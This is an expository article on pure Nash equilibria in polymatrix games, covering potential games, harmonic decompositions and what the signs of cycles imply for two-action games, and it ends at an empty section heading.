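# Pure-strategy Nash equilibria in polymatrix games: existence, enumeration and the structure of the equilibrium set

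## What is a polymatrix game, and what is a pure equilibrium of one?

A polymatrix game is a many-player game built from two-player games. The players form a network, and each pair of linked players plays its own two-player game. A player with five neighbours plays five games at once but must use the same action in all of them, and the player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the five games. A senator who wants to vote with some colleagues and against others is in roughly this position, and *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (Irfan and Ortiz, 2013) applies games of this kind to the US Senate and the Supreme Court.

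An outcome of a game is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is pure if each player chooses a single action, and mixed if players may randomise over their actions. Every polymatrix game has a mixed equilibrium, because Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has one. But some polymatrix games, even very small ones, have no pure equilibrium.

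The model goes back to Janovskaja (1968), *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games* (the author's name is also spelled Yanovskaya). Howson (1972), *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, then gave a constructive proof that an equilibrium exists, generalising a path-following method for linear complementarity problems. According to Belhaiza (2014), *On Perfect Nash Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, Janovskaja had already computed equilibria by the same general approach. This early work concerned mixed equilibria. Most questions about pure equilibria came later, largely from computer science.

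### The definition

A polymatrix game has n players, and player i has a finite set of actions. For each ordered pair of players i and j there is a payoff matrix A_ij, with a row for each action of i and a column for each action of j. The entry A_ij(a, b) is what i receives from the link with j when i plays a and j plays b. A profile is a choice of one action for every player. At the profile (a_1, …, a_n), player i's total payoff is

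u_i = Σ A_ij(a_i, a_j), summed over all players j other than i.

*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) defines the game this way, with rational entries and a zero matrix for any two players who do not interact. According to Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, the original definition covered only complete graphs, where every two players are linked. Any other graph can be made complete by adding links with zero matrices, so the difference doesn't matter. The interaction graph links two players only when one affects the other's payoff.

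The matrix A_ij holds i's payoffs from the link with j, and A_ji holds j's payoffs. The two matrices can be chosen independently, so the players' interests on the link may coincide or conflict. The link can also be one-way. If A_ji is zero and A_ij is not, j's action can affect i's payoff, but i's action has no effect on j's payoff from the link.

A player's payoff in a polymatrix game is a sum of separate payoffs, one for each neighbour, so the effect of j's action on i's payoff does not depend on what the other players do. This restricts the preferences a polymatrix game can express. Suppose player i has two neighbours, each choosing + or −, and wants to play + when they agree and − when they disagree. In a polymatrix game, i's advantage from playing + over − would be a constant plus one contribution from each neighbour. The advantages at (+, +) and (−, −) would then have the same total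 as those at (+, −) and (−, +), because both totals include the same contributions. But i's preference requires the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, so no polymatrix game can express it. A graphical game can, because it uses a full table to give a player's payoff for every combination of the neighbours' actions. Every polymatrix game is therefore a graphical game on the same graph, but some graphical games are not polymatrix games.

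### Best responses, ties and pure equilibria

Given the actions of the other players, player i's best responses are the actions that give i the highest payoff. There is always at least one, and when there are several, i has a tie. A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. It is strict if each player's action is their only best response, so that any player who switched alone would get a lower payoff. In an equilibrium that is not strict, some player could switch without lowering their payoff, but other players' actions might then no longer be best responses. A game is tie-free if no player has a tie, whatever the others do, and every pure equilibrium of such a game is strict.

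The standard example of a game without a pure equilibrium is matching pennies, which has two players and one link. Each player shows + or −. If the signs match, player 1 wins a point from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins a point from player 1. At (+, +) player 2 gains by switching, which leads to (+, −). Player 1 then gains by switching to (−, −), player 2 by switching to (−, +), and player 1 by switching back to (+, +). This cycle includes all four profiles, so none of them is a pure equilibrium. The only equilibrium is mixed, with both players tossing a fair coin.

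A polymatrix game can lack a pure equilibrium even when the two-player game on each link has one. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three players on a one-way ring. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. With only two actions available, they cannot all differ, so at least one player always gains by switching. Each link alone has pure equilibria because one of its two players is indifferent between the actions.

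### Two actions: weights and biases

When every player has just two actions, the matrices boil down to far fewer numbers. Call the actions +1 and −1 and write x_i for player i's choice. What matters for i's decision is the advantage of +1 over −1. Against a neighbour j who plays b, the link contributes

D_ij(b) = A_ij(+, b) − A_ij(−, b)

to this advantage. Since b takes only two values, D_ij is fixed by two numbers, and a straight line passes through any two points. The contribution therefore equals 2(h_ij + W_ij x_j), with

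W_ij = [A_ij(+,+) − A_ij(−,+) − A_ij(+,−) + A_ij(−,−)] / 4,

h_ij = [A_ij(+,+) + A_ij(+,−) − A_ij(−,+) − A_ij(−,−)] / 4.

Let h_i be the sum of the h_ij over all j. The total advantage of +1 is then 2(h_i + Σ W_ij x_j), and this is exactly the advantage that player i would have with the payoff

h_i x_i + x_i Σ W_ij x_j.

The two payoffs differ only by an amount that depends only on the neighbours' actions, so they lead to the same best responses. The weight W_ij measures how j's action affects i's preference. The link is positive if W_ij is above 0, meaning that i favours an action more when j plays it too, and negative if W_ij is below 0. The bias h_i is i's own preference between the actions. A player whose bias is larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute weights on that player always plays the same action.

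A profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when

x_i (h_i + Σ W_ij x_j) ≥ 0 for every player i.

A pure equilibrium is strict when all these inequalities are strict. If one of them holds with equality, that player is indifferent between their two actions. Matching pennies, which has W_12 = 1, W_21 = −1 and no biases, has no pure equilibrium. One would require both x_1 x_2 ≥ 0 and −x_1 x_2 ≥ 0, but x_1 x_2 is always 1 or −1.

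Irfan and Ortiz proved this equivalence in both directions. To go back from weights to matrices, one spreads each player's bias evenly over that player's links. They also note that the reduction preserves mixed equilibria. It does not preserve payoffs, because it discards the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the neighbours' actions, so the weights and biases are enough to find the equilibria but not to tell which of them gives the players the highest payoffs.

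These games have several names. Irfan and Ortiz call them linear influence games, write w_ji for the influence of j on i, and use a threshold b_i = −h_i. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) uses the same name and threshold but reverses the indices to w_ij. Vanelli and colleagues call them signed network games and use the notation above.

### A worked example with three players

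Take matching pennies between players 1 and 2 and add a third player. Player 1 is drawn to both others, and twice as strongly to player 3: W_12 = 1 and W_13 = 2. Player 2 wants only to differ from player 1: W_21 = −1. Player 3 looks only at player 1, with these payoffs:

- 4 for playing + when player 1 plays +
- 0 for playing − when player 1 plays +
- 1 for either action when player 1 plays −

The formulas give W_31 = (4 − 0 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1 and h_3 = (4 + 1 − 0 − 1)/4 = 1. All other weights and biases are zero. The table lists x_i(h_i + Σ W_ij x_j) for each player at all eight profiles. A negative value means the player would gain by switching.

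| Profile (x_1, x_2, x_3) | Player 1: x_1(x_2 + 2x_3) | Player 2: −x_2 x_1 | Player 3: x_3(1 + x_1) | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | 3 | −1 | 2 | no |
| (+, +, −) | −1 | −1 | −2 | no |
| (+, −, +) | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes, strict |
| (+, −, −) | −3 | 1 | −2 | no |
| (−, +, +) | −3 | 1 | 0 | no |
| (−, +, −) | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes, with a tie |
| (−, −, +) | −1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| (−, −, −) | 3 | −1 | 0 | no |

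The game has two pure equilibria, although players 1 and 2 alone would have none. Player 3's influence determines player 1's action, and player 2 can then choose the opposite action.

In the second equilibrium, player 3 is indifferent between + and −. If h_3 rises from 1 to 1.1, player 3 prefers + even when player 1 plays −, and only (+, −, +) remains an equilibrium. If h_3 falls to 0.9, both equilibria are strict. This sensitivity is why results about pure equilibria often depend on whether a theorem allows ties.

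### The size of the description, and what counts as hard

Checking every profile is practical for three players with two actions each. With 30 such players there are 2^30 profiles, a little over a billion, and each additional player doubles the number. Whether this makes the problem hard depends on how we write the game down, because computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with that length.

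A general game needs a table of every player's payoff at every profile, which takes n·m^n numbers for n players with m actions each. A graphical game in which each player depends on at most Δ others needs about n·m^(Δ+1) numbers (Lampis and Lu, 2026, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*). A polymatrix game needs at most n(n − 1) matrices with m² numbers in each. For 30 players with two actions each, the counts are as follows.

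| Way of writing the game | Everyone linked to everyone | Three neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | about 32 billion | about 32 billion |
| Graphical game | about 32 billion | 480 |
| Polymatrix game, as matrices | 3,480 | 360 |
| Polymatrix game, as weights and biases | 900 | 120 |

When each player has few neighbours, one can quickly translate a polymatrix game into a graphical game of similar size. But a player's table in the graphical game grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, while the total size of the player's matrices grows only linearly. An algorithm that is efficient for graphical games may therefore be impractical for a polymatrix game in which even one player has many neighbours.

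Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, observe that finding a pure equilibrium is computationally interesting only when the payoffs are given in compressed form, since otherwise one can simply scan the table. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, show that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes only logarithmic memory when the full table is given, so the problem is computationally easy. For graphical games the same question is NP-complete, even when each player has at most a fixed number of neighbours. Scanning all profiles is no slower for graphical games, but it takes much longer relative to the size of the input, which is much shorter. Hardness for graphical games does not automatically carry over to polymatrix games, because a hard graphical game may use preferences that no sum of pairwise payoffs can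 reproduce.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a polymatrix game has a pure equilibrium is such a question, as *Social Network Games* (2012) notes. The proof is the equilibrium profile itself, and checking it takes a few sums per player. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP.

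#P is the class of counting problems that go with NP. It asks how many valid proofs there are, which here means how many pure equilibria the game has. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the number also knows whether it is zero.

PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Every candidate has a score, and a fast procedure either finds a better candidate nearby or shows that there is none. The task is to find a candidate that the procedure cannot improve. One must exist because there are finitely many candidates and each improvement raises the score, but reaching it this way may take exponentially many steps. Finding a pure equilibrium fits this pattern in games with an exact potential, a single function of the strategy profile that changes by exactly what a deviating player gains or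 loses. Fabrikant and colleagues describe a PLS-complete problem as intuitively as hard as finding any object whose existence follows from a potential function.

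## Which pairwise payoffs guarantee a pure equilibrium?

Suppose that the two players on each link always get equal payoffs from it. Let Φ be the sum of these shared payoffs over all links, counting each link once. When player i switches action, only the payoffs on i's links change, so Φ changes by exactly as much as i's payoff does. At a profile that maximizes Φ, no player can gain by switching, because any gain would also raise Φ. Such a profile is therefore a pure equilibrium.

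Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Potential Games*, made this argument general. They call a function Φ of the profile an exact potential if

u_i(a′) − u_i(a) = Φ(a′) − Φ(a)

whenever the profiles a and a′ differ only in the action of player i. The players need not receive equal payoffs. It is enough that one function records what each of them gains or loses by switching. Every finite game with an exact potential has a pure equilibrium, since Φ must have a maximum. It may have several, because a profile is an equilibrium whenever no single switch raises Φ, even if some distant profile has a higher value. Players who keep making improving switches, one at a time, also end at an equilibrium, though this may take them a long time.

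### Testing one pair at a time

Monderer and Shapley test whether a game has an exact potential using cycles of four switches. Player i switches from a to a′, player j from b to b′, then i back to a and j back to b, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. For each switch, we count the change in payoff to the player who makes it. If the game has an exact potential Φ, each of these changes equals the change in Φ, so they sum to zero over the cycle. Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if the sum is zero for every such cycle.

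In a polymatrix game the test becomes much simpler. Let k be some third player, who plays c throughout. Player i's first switch changes the payoff from the link with k by A_ik(a′, c) − A_ik(a, c), and the switch back changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The same happens with j's links to third players. All that remains is the condition

A_ij(a, b) − A_ij(a′, b) − A_ij(a, b′) + A_ij(a′, b′) = A_ji(b, a) − A_ji(b′, a) − A_ji(b, a′) + A_ji(b′, a′),

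which involves only the two matrices on the link between i and j. It is also exactly the condition for the two-player game on that link to have an exact potential. So a polymatrix game has an exact potential if and only if every one of its two-player games has one, and the potential of the whole game is the sum of theirs.

For 30 players with two actions each, the pairwise test checks 435 equations, one for each pair of players. The general test checks about 117 billion cycles, because each pair has 2^28 ways to fix the other 28 players' actions. Hino (2011) found a condition that reduces the computation for games of any form, but the description of a polymatrix game already provides the necessary structure.

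A one-way link fails the test if it has any effect on behaviour. When A_ji is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and the left-hand side is zero for all actions only if i's preferences do not depend on j's action. So in an exact potential game, if i's preferences depend on j's action, j's preferences must also depend on i's action.

### Two actions: symmetric weights

With two actions, the left-hand side of the condition is 4W_ij and the right-hand side is 4W_ji. The game has an exact potential exactly when W_ij = W_ji for every pair, and the potential is then

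Φ(x) = Σ h_i x_i + Σ W_ij x_i x_j,

where the second sum counts each pair once. The biases can take any values.

*Graphical Potential Games* (Babichenko and Tamuz, 2014) gives an example with blue and red links. A player gains one point for each neighbour on a blue link who plays the same action and loses one point for each neighbour on a red link who does. The weights are 1/2 on blue links and −1/2 on red ones, in both directions. The number of blue links with matching actions minus the number of red links with matching actions is a potential, so the game has a pure equilibrium however the links are coloured. (The paper has blue links in both counts, evidently by mistake.)

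In a triangle with three red links, each player wants to differ from both of the others. They cannot all differ, so at least one link must join players with matching actions. All six profiles with exactly one such link are pure equilibria. The two players who match are each indifferent, since switching would only make them match the third player instead. In the one-way ring of Vanelli and colleagues, the three players also want to differ, but each cares about only one of the others, and no pure equilibrium exists. The two games have the same three links and the same negative signs, but the influence is mutual only in the triangle.

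Exact symmetry is more than one needs. Multiplying all of player i's payoffs by a positive number d_i leaves i's best responses unchanged, and turns the weight W_ij into d_i W_ij. If there are positive numbers with

d_i W_ij = d_j W_ji for every pair,

the rescaled game has an exact potential, and the original game has the same equilibria. Its potential is Σ d_i h_i x_i + Σ d_i W_ij x_i x_j, with each pair counted once. This is a weighted potential of the original game: when player i gains some amount by switching, the potential rises by d_i times that amount. If W_12 = 3 and W_21 = 1, for instance, d_1 = 1 and d_2 = 3 will do.

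Suitable numbers exist when the two weights on each link have the same sign or are both zero, and the product of the weights around every cycle of links is the same in both directions. We can construct them by fixing d_i for one player and working outwards along the links, setting each new d_j to d_i W_ij / W_ji. A link that closes a cycle connects two players whose numbers are already fixed, and the product condition ensures that these numbers satisfy d_i W_ij = d_j W_ji. A tree has no cycles, so the sign condition is enough.

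None of these conditions is necessary for a pure equilibrium. On a triangle with no biases, let W_12 be 2 and all the other weights 1. The product of the weights around the triangle is 2 in one direction and 1 in the other, so there is no weighted potential, but all players choosing + is still an equilibrium. The three-player example in the previous section also had two pure equilibria, even though it contained a game of matching pennies, where the weights have opposite signs and no positive rescaling can make them equal.

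### The same game on every link

Many models put the same two-player game on every link of a network. Dyer and Mohanaraj's *Pairwise Interaction Games* studies the case where this game is symmetric, meaning both players have the same actions and the same payoff matrix A. The entry A(a, b) is what a player gets for playing a against a neighbour who plays b.

Adding a constant to a column of A changes no equilibrium, because a player receives the constant for each neighbour who plays that column's action, whatever the player does. If A is symmetric, so that A(a, b) = A(b, a), both players on a link get the same payoff and the game has a potential. It is therefore useful to ask whether adding constants to the columns of A can make it symmetric.

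With two actions, subtracting a constant from each column can always make A symmetric. Let the first row of A be P, T and the second S, R. Subtracting S from the first column and T from the second leaves P − S and R − T on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every two-action game of this kind therefore has a pure equilibrium on every network. If both diagonal entries are positive, players want to match their neighbours, and if both are negative, they want to differ. If the signs are opposite, one action is always better. The game can also vary from link to link, because any symmetric two-action game gives W_ij = W_ji. The result does not apply to matching pennies because its two players have different roles, one trying to match and the other to differ.

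With three or more actions the method can fail. Write K(a, b) = A(a, b) − A(b, a) for the amount by which a does better against b than b does against a. Column constants can remove these differences exactly when

K(a, b) + K(b, c) + K(c, a) = 0

for every three actions. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, going round the three actions in the order in which each beats the next gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

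### Potentials that split along the graph

The potential of a polymatrix game is a sum over links. Babichenko and Tamuz studied graphical games, where payoffs may depend on the neighbours' actions in any way, and proved that a potential is always a sum of local potentials, one for each maximal clique. A clique is a set of players who are all neighbours of one another, and it is maximal if no other player can join it. In their proof, they give each profile a probability proportional to e^Φ, where Φ is the potential, and apply the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which describes how such distributions factorise over a graph.

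If the graph has no triangles, its largest cliques are single links. In *Graphical Potential Games*, an independent paper with the same title, Ortiz (2015) concluded that every graphical game that has an exact or weighted potential on such a graph is equivalent to a polymatrix game. So on trees, grids and cycles of four or more players, allowing arbitrary payoff tables adds no potential games beyond those equivalent to polymatrix games. No polymatrix game can express the player from the previous section who wants to play + when two neighbours agree and − when they disagree, so no game on a tree with such a player has an exact or weighted potential.

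On graphs with triangles, a graphical game's potential may contain terms that depend on three or more players at once. *Separable Games* (Arditti, Como and Fagnani, 2020) shows that the potential of a polymatrix game is a sum of terms that each depend only on two linked players, even when the graph has triangles.

### The part of a game that has no potential

Most polymatrix games fail the pairwise test, but one can measure how far they are from passing it. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, proved that every finite game is the sum of three games:

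- a potential game
- a harmonic game, in which the gains and losses from all possible single switches add up to zero at every profile
- a nonstrategic game, in which no player's own action affects that player's payoff

The nonstrategic part does not affect equilibria, but the harmonic part can prevent pure ones. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from all single-player switches at any action profile add up to zero. No switch brings a gain at a pure equilibrium, so none can bring a loss either. A harmonic game can therefore have a pure equilibrium only where every player is indifferent between all their actions, and a tie-free harmonic game has none. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both harmonic.

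With two actions per player, the gains and losses at a profile x sum to zero for every x only if all biases are zero and W_ij = −W_ji. So the potential part keeps the biases and has weights (W_ij + W_ji)/2, while the harmonic part has weights (W_ij − W_ji)/2. The harmonic part is a game of matching pennies on each link, with stakes set by the difference between the two weights. Candogan and colleagues give a similar formula for two players with m actions each. Let A and B be the two players' payoffs, adjusted so that each player's payoffs average zero over their own actions. Their payoffs in the potential part are (A + B)/2 + Γ and (A + B)/2 − Γ, where Γ(a, b) is 1/(2m) times the difference between the sum of row a of A and the sum of column b of B. The harmonic part is the remainder.

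The three-player game of the previous section shows how the parts interact. Its potential part has a bias of 1 for player 3 and a weight of 1.5 between players 1 and 3, so its potential is x_3 + 1.5x_1x_3. Players 1 and 3 have no incentive to deviate at (+, +) or (−, −), and player 2 is indifferent, so the potential part has four pure equilibria. The harmonic part contains matching pennies between players 1 and 2, in which player 2 prefers to differ from player 1, and adding it leaves two of the four equilibria.

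A large enough harmonic part can remove all pure equilibria. But at an equilibrium of the potential part, player i can gain at most Σ |W_ij − W_ji| by switching in the full game, where the sum is over i's neighbours. Every two-action polymatrix game therefore has a profile from which no player can gain more than the largest of these sums by switching. Matching pennies attains this bound, because the sum is 2 for both players and at every profile one of them can gain 2 by switching.

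Arditti, Como and Fagnani (2020), in *Graphical Games and Decomposition*, asked whether the two parts keep the structure of the original game. If the original game is polymatrix, both parts are too, and neither links players who were not linked before, although one-way links become two-way. This holds because one can split each two-player game separately and add up the pieces. For instance, a one-way weight of 1 becomes a mutual weight of 1/2 plus a game of matching pennies with weights 1/2 and −1/2.

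This does not hold for graphical games in general. *Separable Games* gives an example in which players on a ring either buy a good or borrow it from a neighbour who has bought it. Each player's payoff depends only on the two players next to them, but their payoffs in the game's potential and harmonic parts also depend on players two steps away.

A game with a harmonic part can still have a weighted potential. In another example from *Separable Games*, players stand in a line and each gets one point if all their neighbours play the same action as they do. A player at the end has only one neighbour and responds to that neighbour with weight 1/2, while the neighbour responds with weight 1/4. The harmonic part consists of two games of matching pennies, one at each end of the line. Because the weights have the same sign and a line is a tree, doubling the payoffs of all the players between the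 two ends gives a game with an exact potential.

### From two players to a network

*Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) examines whether a network has a pure equilibrium when every link carries the same symmetric two-player game and that game has a pure equilibrium (a, b). If the graph is bipartite, meaning that one can divide the players into two sides with links only between the sides, then it is an equilibrium for everyone on one side to play a and everyone on the other to play b. Each player faces the same action from every neighbour, so a best response to one neighbour is a best response to all of them. If a and b are the same action, this works on any graph.

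When a and b differ and the graph is not bipartite, the construction fails, and a pure equilibrium may not exist. For every graph that is not bipartite, Davis and colleagues construct a game that has pure equilibria when two players play it but none when it is played on that graph. If the graph has n players, the game has two families of n + 1 actions. Players who choose from different families get one point each, which is the most either can get, so any such pair of actions is an equilibrium for two players. Within a family, the actions form a ring in which each beats the next. A win earns slightly less than one point, and a loss or a tie earns nothing.

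Since the graph is not bipartite, two neighbours must choose actions from the same family. They belong to a maximal connected group of players who use that family. The family has more actions than the group has players, so somewhere on the ring an action that someone in the group plays is followed by one that nobody in the group plays. A player using the first of these actions beats no one in the group, but could switch within the family and beat a neighbour without losing anything from neighbours who use the other family. Therefore no profile is an equilibrium. The result of Dyer and Mohanaraj shows that such an example needs at least three actions.

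Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium for two players or on a cycle of any length. Each player on a cycle has two neighbours. The table gives the payoff of each action in two cases, and the others follow by relabelling the actions.

| Neighbours play | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock and rock | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| rock and scissors | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In both cases the only best response beats at least one neighbour and loses to neither. There is therefore no pure equilibrium, because every player would beat a neighbour, and that neighbour, by losing, would not be playing a best response.

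The argument depends on losses being worse than ties. Davis and colleagues use a version in which a loss pays 0, the same as a tie, and there the triangle has a pure equilibrium with one player on each action. Each player beats one neighbour and gets 0 for losing to the other. If a loss pays −1 instead, the player on rock would do better by switching to scissors, which beats paper and ties with scissors.

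Other networks can have pure equilibria even when a loss gives −1. Take six players in two groups of three, with a link between every two players from different groups, and let each group have one player on rock, one on paper and one on scissors. Each player faces each action once, so every action gives a total payoff of 0 and nobody gains by switching. Davis and colleagues prove that for every symmetric two-player game with whole-number payoffs, some network of this shape has a pure equilibrium. The two-player game has a mixed equilibrium in which both players use the same rational probabilities, and in a suitably large network each group can play the actions in exactly those proportions.

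Dyer and Mohanaraj's results explain why rock-paper-scissors needs such a network. The payoffs of the three actions against any set of neighbours add up to zero, so a best response always earns at least 0. All the players' payoffs also add up to zero, so at a pure equilibrium everyone gets 0 and no action gives more. This is possible only if each player has equal numbers of neighbours playing rock, paper and scissors. The number of neighbours must then be a multiple of three, which again excludes cycles. But having a multiple of three neighbours is not sufficient. If four players are all linked to one another, each has three neighbours, but two of the four must share an action, and each of the other two then has two neighbours playing it. Dyer and Mohanaraj also show that deciding whether a given network allows a suitable arrangement is NP-complete for a wide class of zero-sum games that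 includes rock-paper-scissors.

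## With two actions, what do the signs of the cycles imply?

Whether a two-action game has an exact potential depends on the sizes of its weights, but the signs of the weights alone can sometimes guarantee or rule out a pure equilibrium. The effect of the signs depends on the directed cycles that the links form. A cycle is positive if it has an even number of negative links and negative otherwise.

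### Best responses as a Boolean network

In a tie-free game, each player i has exactly one best response to the others' actions:

f_i(x) = +1 if h_i + Σ W_ij x_j > 0, and −1 if h_i + Σ W_ij x_j < 0.

A function of this form is a threshold function. Together, the n functions map each profile x to a profile f(x) in which every player plays their best response to x. A map like f, from n two-valued variables to n two-valued variables, is a Boolean network. The profile x is a pure equilibrium exactly when it is a fixed point of f, meaning f(x) = x.

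This identification only restates the definition of a pure equilibrium. *Neural networks and games* (2026) spells it out for symmetric weights, where the stable states of a Hopfield network, a model of two-state neurons, are the equilibria of a game with a potential. The useful theorems come from work on gene networks. Biologists model each gene as active or inactive, and genes can activate or inhibit one another. Biologists often know the signs of these influences but not the exact rules, as *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks* (Richard, 2015) explains, so mathematicians have asked what the signs alone imply about the fixed points. Their theorems apply to any Boolean functions, including the threshold functions of a game.

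A game's signed graph has a link from j to i, with the sign of W_ij, whenever W_ij is not zero. A Boolean network has this link only if j's action can also change i's best response, in which case we call the link effective. In the three-player example of the first section, player 3 alone determines player 1's best response, so the link from player 2 to player 1 is not effective. If the signed graph has no positive cycles, neither does the graph of effective links, and the same is true of negative cycles. Theorems that assume only the absence of cycles therefore hold for either graph.

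### No cycles: exactly one equilibrium

Robert proved that a Boolean network without cycles has exactly one fixed point, which *Period Piece* (2026) calls the seminal result in the area. In a game without cycles, one can order the players so that each depends only on earlier ones. The first player depends on nobody and has a single best action. That fixes the second player's best response, and so on. This argument works for any number of actions, as long as there are no ties.

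Robert's theorem also shows that if all players repeatedly switch to their best responses at the same time, they reach the equilibrium within n rounds from any starting profile. If they switch one at a time in the right order, one pass is enough.

Two players who influence each other form a cycle of length two, so the theorem applies only when all effective influence runs one way. The three-player example meets this condition when h_3 is 1.1, because player 3 then always plays +, which determines player 1's action and then player 2's.

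### No positive cycles: at most one equilibrium

The biologist René Thomas proposed that a system can have several stable states only if it contains a positive cycle. The Boolean version, known as Thomas's first rule, is that a network without positive cycles has at most one fixed point. Richard reports that Aracena proved this rule and that Remy, Ruet and Thieffry independently proved a stronger version.

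For games, the proof comes down to adding two inequalities. Suppose a tie-free game has two different equilibria x and y, and let I be the set of players who act differently in them. For a player i in I, we have y_i = −x_i, and the equilibrium conditions are

x_i (h_i + Σ W_ij x_j) > 0 and y_i (h_i + Σ W_ij y_j) > 0.

In the sum of the two, the bias cancels, and so do the contributions of all players outside I. What remains is

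2 Σ W_ij y_i y_j > 0, summed over the players j in I.

At least one term must be positive, so some player j in I has a link to i with the same sign as y_i y_j. Since j is also in I, another player in I has such a link to j, and so on. There are finitely many players, so following these links backwards eventually repeats a player and closes a cycle. The sign of this cycle is the product of the terms y_i y_j along it. Each player on the cycle appears in exactly two terms, so the product is +1 and the cycle is positive.

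The proof also shows that every player on this cycle acts differently in the two equilibria. The number of players whose actions differ between any two equilibria is therefore at least the length of the shortest positive cycle.

A game without positive cycles may have no equilibrium. A group of players is strongly connected if effective links lead from any member to any other, possibly through other members. Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas (2020), in *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network*, point out that a network without positive cycles has no fixed point if it contains a strongly connected group of two or more players that nothing outside the group influences.

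To see why, suppose x is an equilibrium and i is a member of such a group. At least one effective link into i must favour x_i, meaning that it comes from a player j and has the same sign as x_i x_j. If all the effective links into i opposed x_i and i still played it, then i would play x_i whatever the others did, and none of those links would be effective. Since no influence enters the group from outside, j is also a member. Following these links backwards therefore closes a positive cycle, as before, which contradicts the assumption that the game has none.

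This explains the two standard examples of games without a pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, one link is positive and the other negative, so the two players form a negative cycle that no other player influences. In the one-way ring of three players who each want to differ from the next, all three links are negative, so the cycle is negative too. With four players, the cycle is positive, and the game has two pure equilibria, in both of which the actions alternate around the ring.

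This result requires the links to be effective. If player 1 in matching pennies has a bias of 2 towards +, player 2 cannot change player 1's best response. Player 1 plays +, player 2 plays −, and this is an equilibrium.

If a game without positive cycles has an equilibrium, some player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. Otherwise every player would have an effective incoming link, and some strongly connected group would have no influence from outside. Once we fix that player's action, the remaining game still has an equilibrium and no positive cycles, so another player has a dominant action. Repeating this step finds the whole equilibrium. Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas show that simultaneous best responses also reach it within n rounds from any profile. If the profile still changes in round n + 1, the game has no pure equilibrium.

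### No negative cycles: at least one equilibrium

A Boolean network without negative cycles has at least one fixed point. Richard describes this theorem as an easy application of another result of Aracena. For games, one can prove the theorem by relabelling actions.

If we swap the names of player i's two actions, + and −, the game itself stays the same, but i's bias and every link into or out of i change sign. If we relabel several players, a link between two of them changes sign twice and so keeps its original sign. In general, if σ_i is −1 for the players we relabel and +1 for the others, the new weights are σ_i W_ij σ_j and the new biases are σ_i h_i. Vanelli and colleagues call this a gauge transformation and show that it matches the equilibria of the original and relabelled games one to one.

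Relabelling a player's actions never changes the sign of a cycle, because it flips both the link by which the cycle enters that player and the link by which it leaves. For example, two players who want to differ have two negative links. Relabelling one player makes both links positive, which turns the game into a coordination game, where both want to match. In matching pennies, one link is positive and the other is negative. Relabelling a player swaps their signs, so one link is always negative.

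A network is structurally balanced if its players can be divided into two groups, with no negative links within either group and no positive links between them. Swapping the labels of the two actions for every player in one group then makes all the links positive. By a theorem of Cartwright and Harary, which Richard uses, a network is balanced exactly when it has no negative cycle once the directions of the links are ignored.

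Balance is a stronger condition than having no negative directed cycle. Suppose player 1 has positive links to players 2 and 3, and player 2 has a negative link to player 3. The network has no directed cycles, but it is not balanced, because the positive links put all three players in the same group while the negative link requires players 2 and 3 to be in different groups. The two conditions are equivalent within a strongly connected component.

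Once all links are positive, finding an equilibrium is easy:

1. Start from any profile and let players switch from − to + whenever they gain by it, one at a time, until nobody else wants to. Each switch makes + more attractive to the others.
2. Let players switch from + to − whenever they gain by it. Each of these switches makes + less attractive to the others, so nobody playing − will want to switch back.

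Each player switches at most twice, and at the end no player can gain by switching. For balanced networks, Vanelli and colleagues likewise show that best responses can lead from every profile to an equilibrium. They also study balanced groups within larger unbalanced networks, which the next section covers.

If a network has no negative directed cycle, each of its strongly connected components is balanced, even if the whole network is not. One can therefore start with the components that no outside player influences and find an equilibrium for each. The actions in these equilibria act as fixed biases on the components they influence, so the same method works there. Repeating this gives an equilibrium of the whole game, even when some players are indifferent between their actions.

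Aracena proved that if the whole game is strongly connected through effective links and has no negative cycle, it has two equilibria between which every player's action differs. In one equilibrium, one of the two balanced groups plays + and the other plays −. In the other equilibrium, the groups swap actions. The smallest example is a coordination pair with W_12 = W_21 = 1 and no biases. Its cycle is positive, and its equilibria are (+, +) and (−, −).

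These results do not depend on the sizes of the weights. The triangle in the previous section has no weighted potential, but all its links are positive, so it must have an equilibrium.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the triangle where each player wants to differ from both others, the two directions around the triangle give two negative cycles, each with three negative links. The game still has equilibria because its symmetric weights give it a potential. Adding a bias of 0.1 toward + for each player removes the ties and keeps the potential. The game then has three equilibria, in which two players choose + and one chooses −.

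### A bound on the number of equilibria

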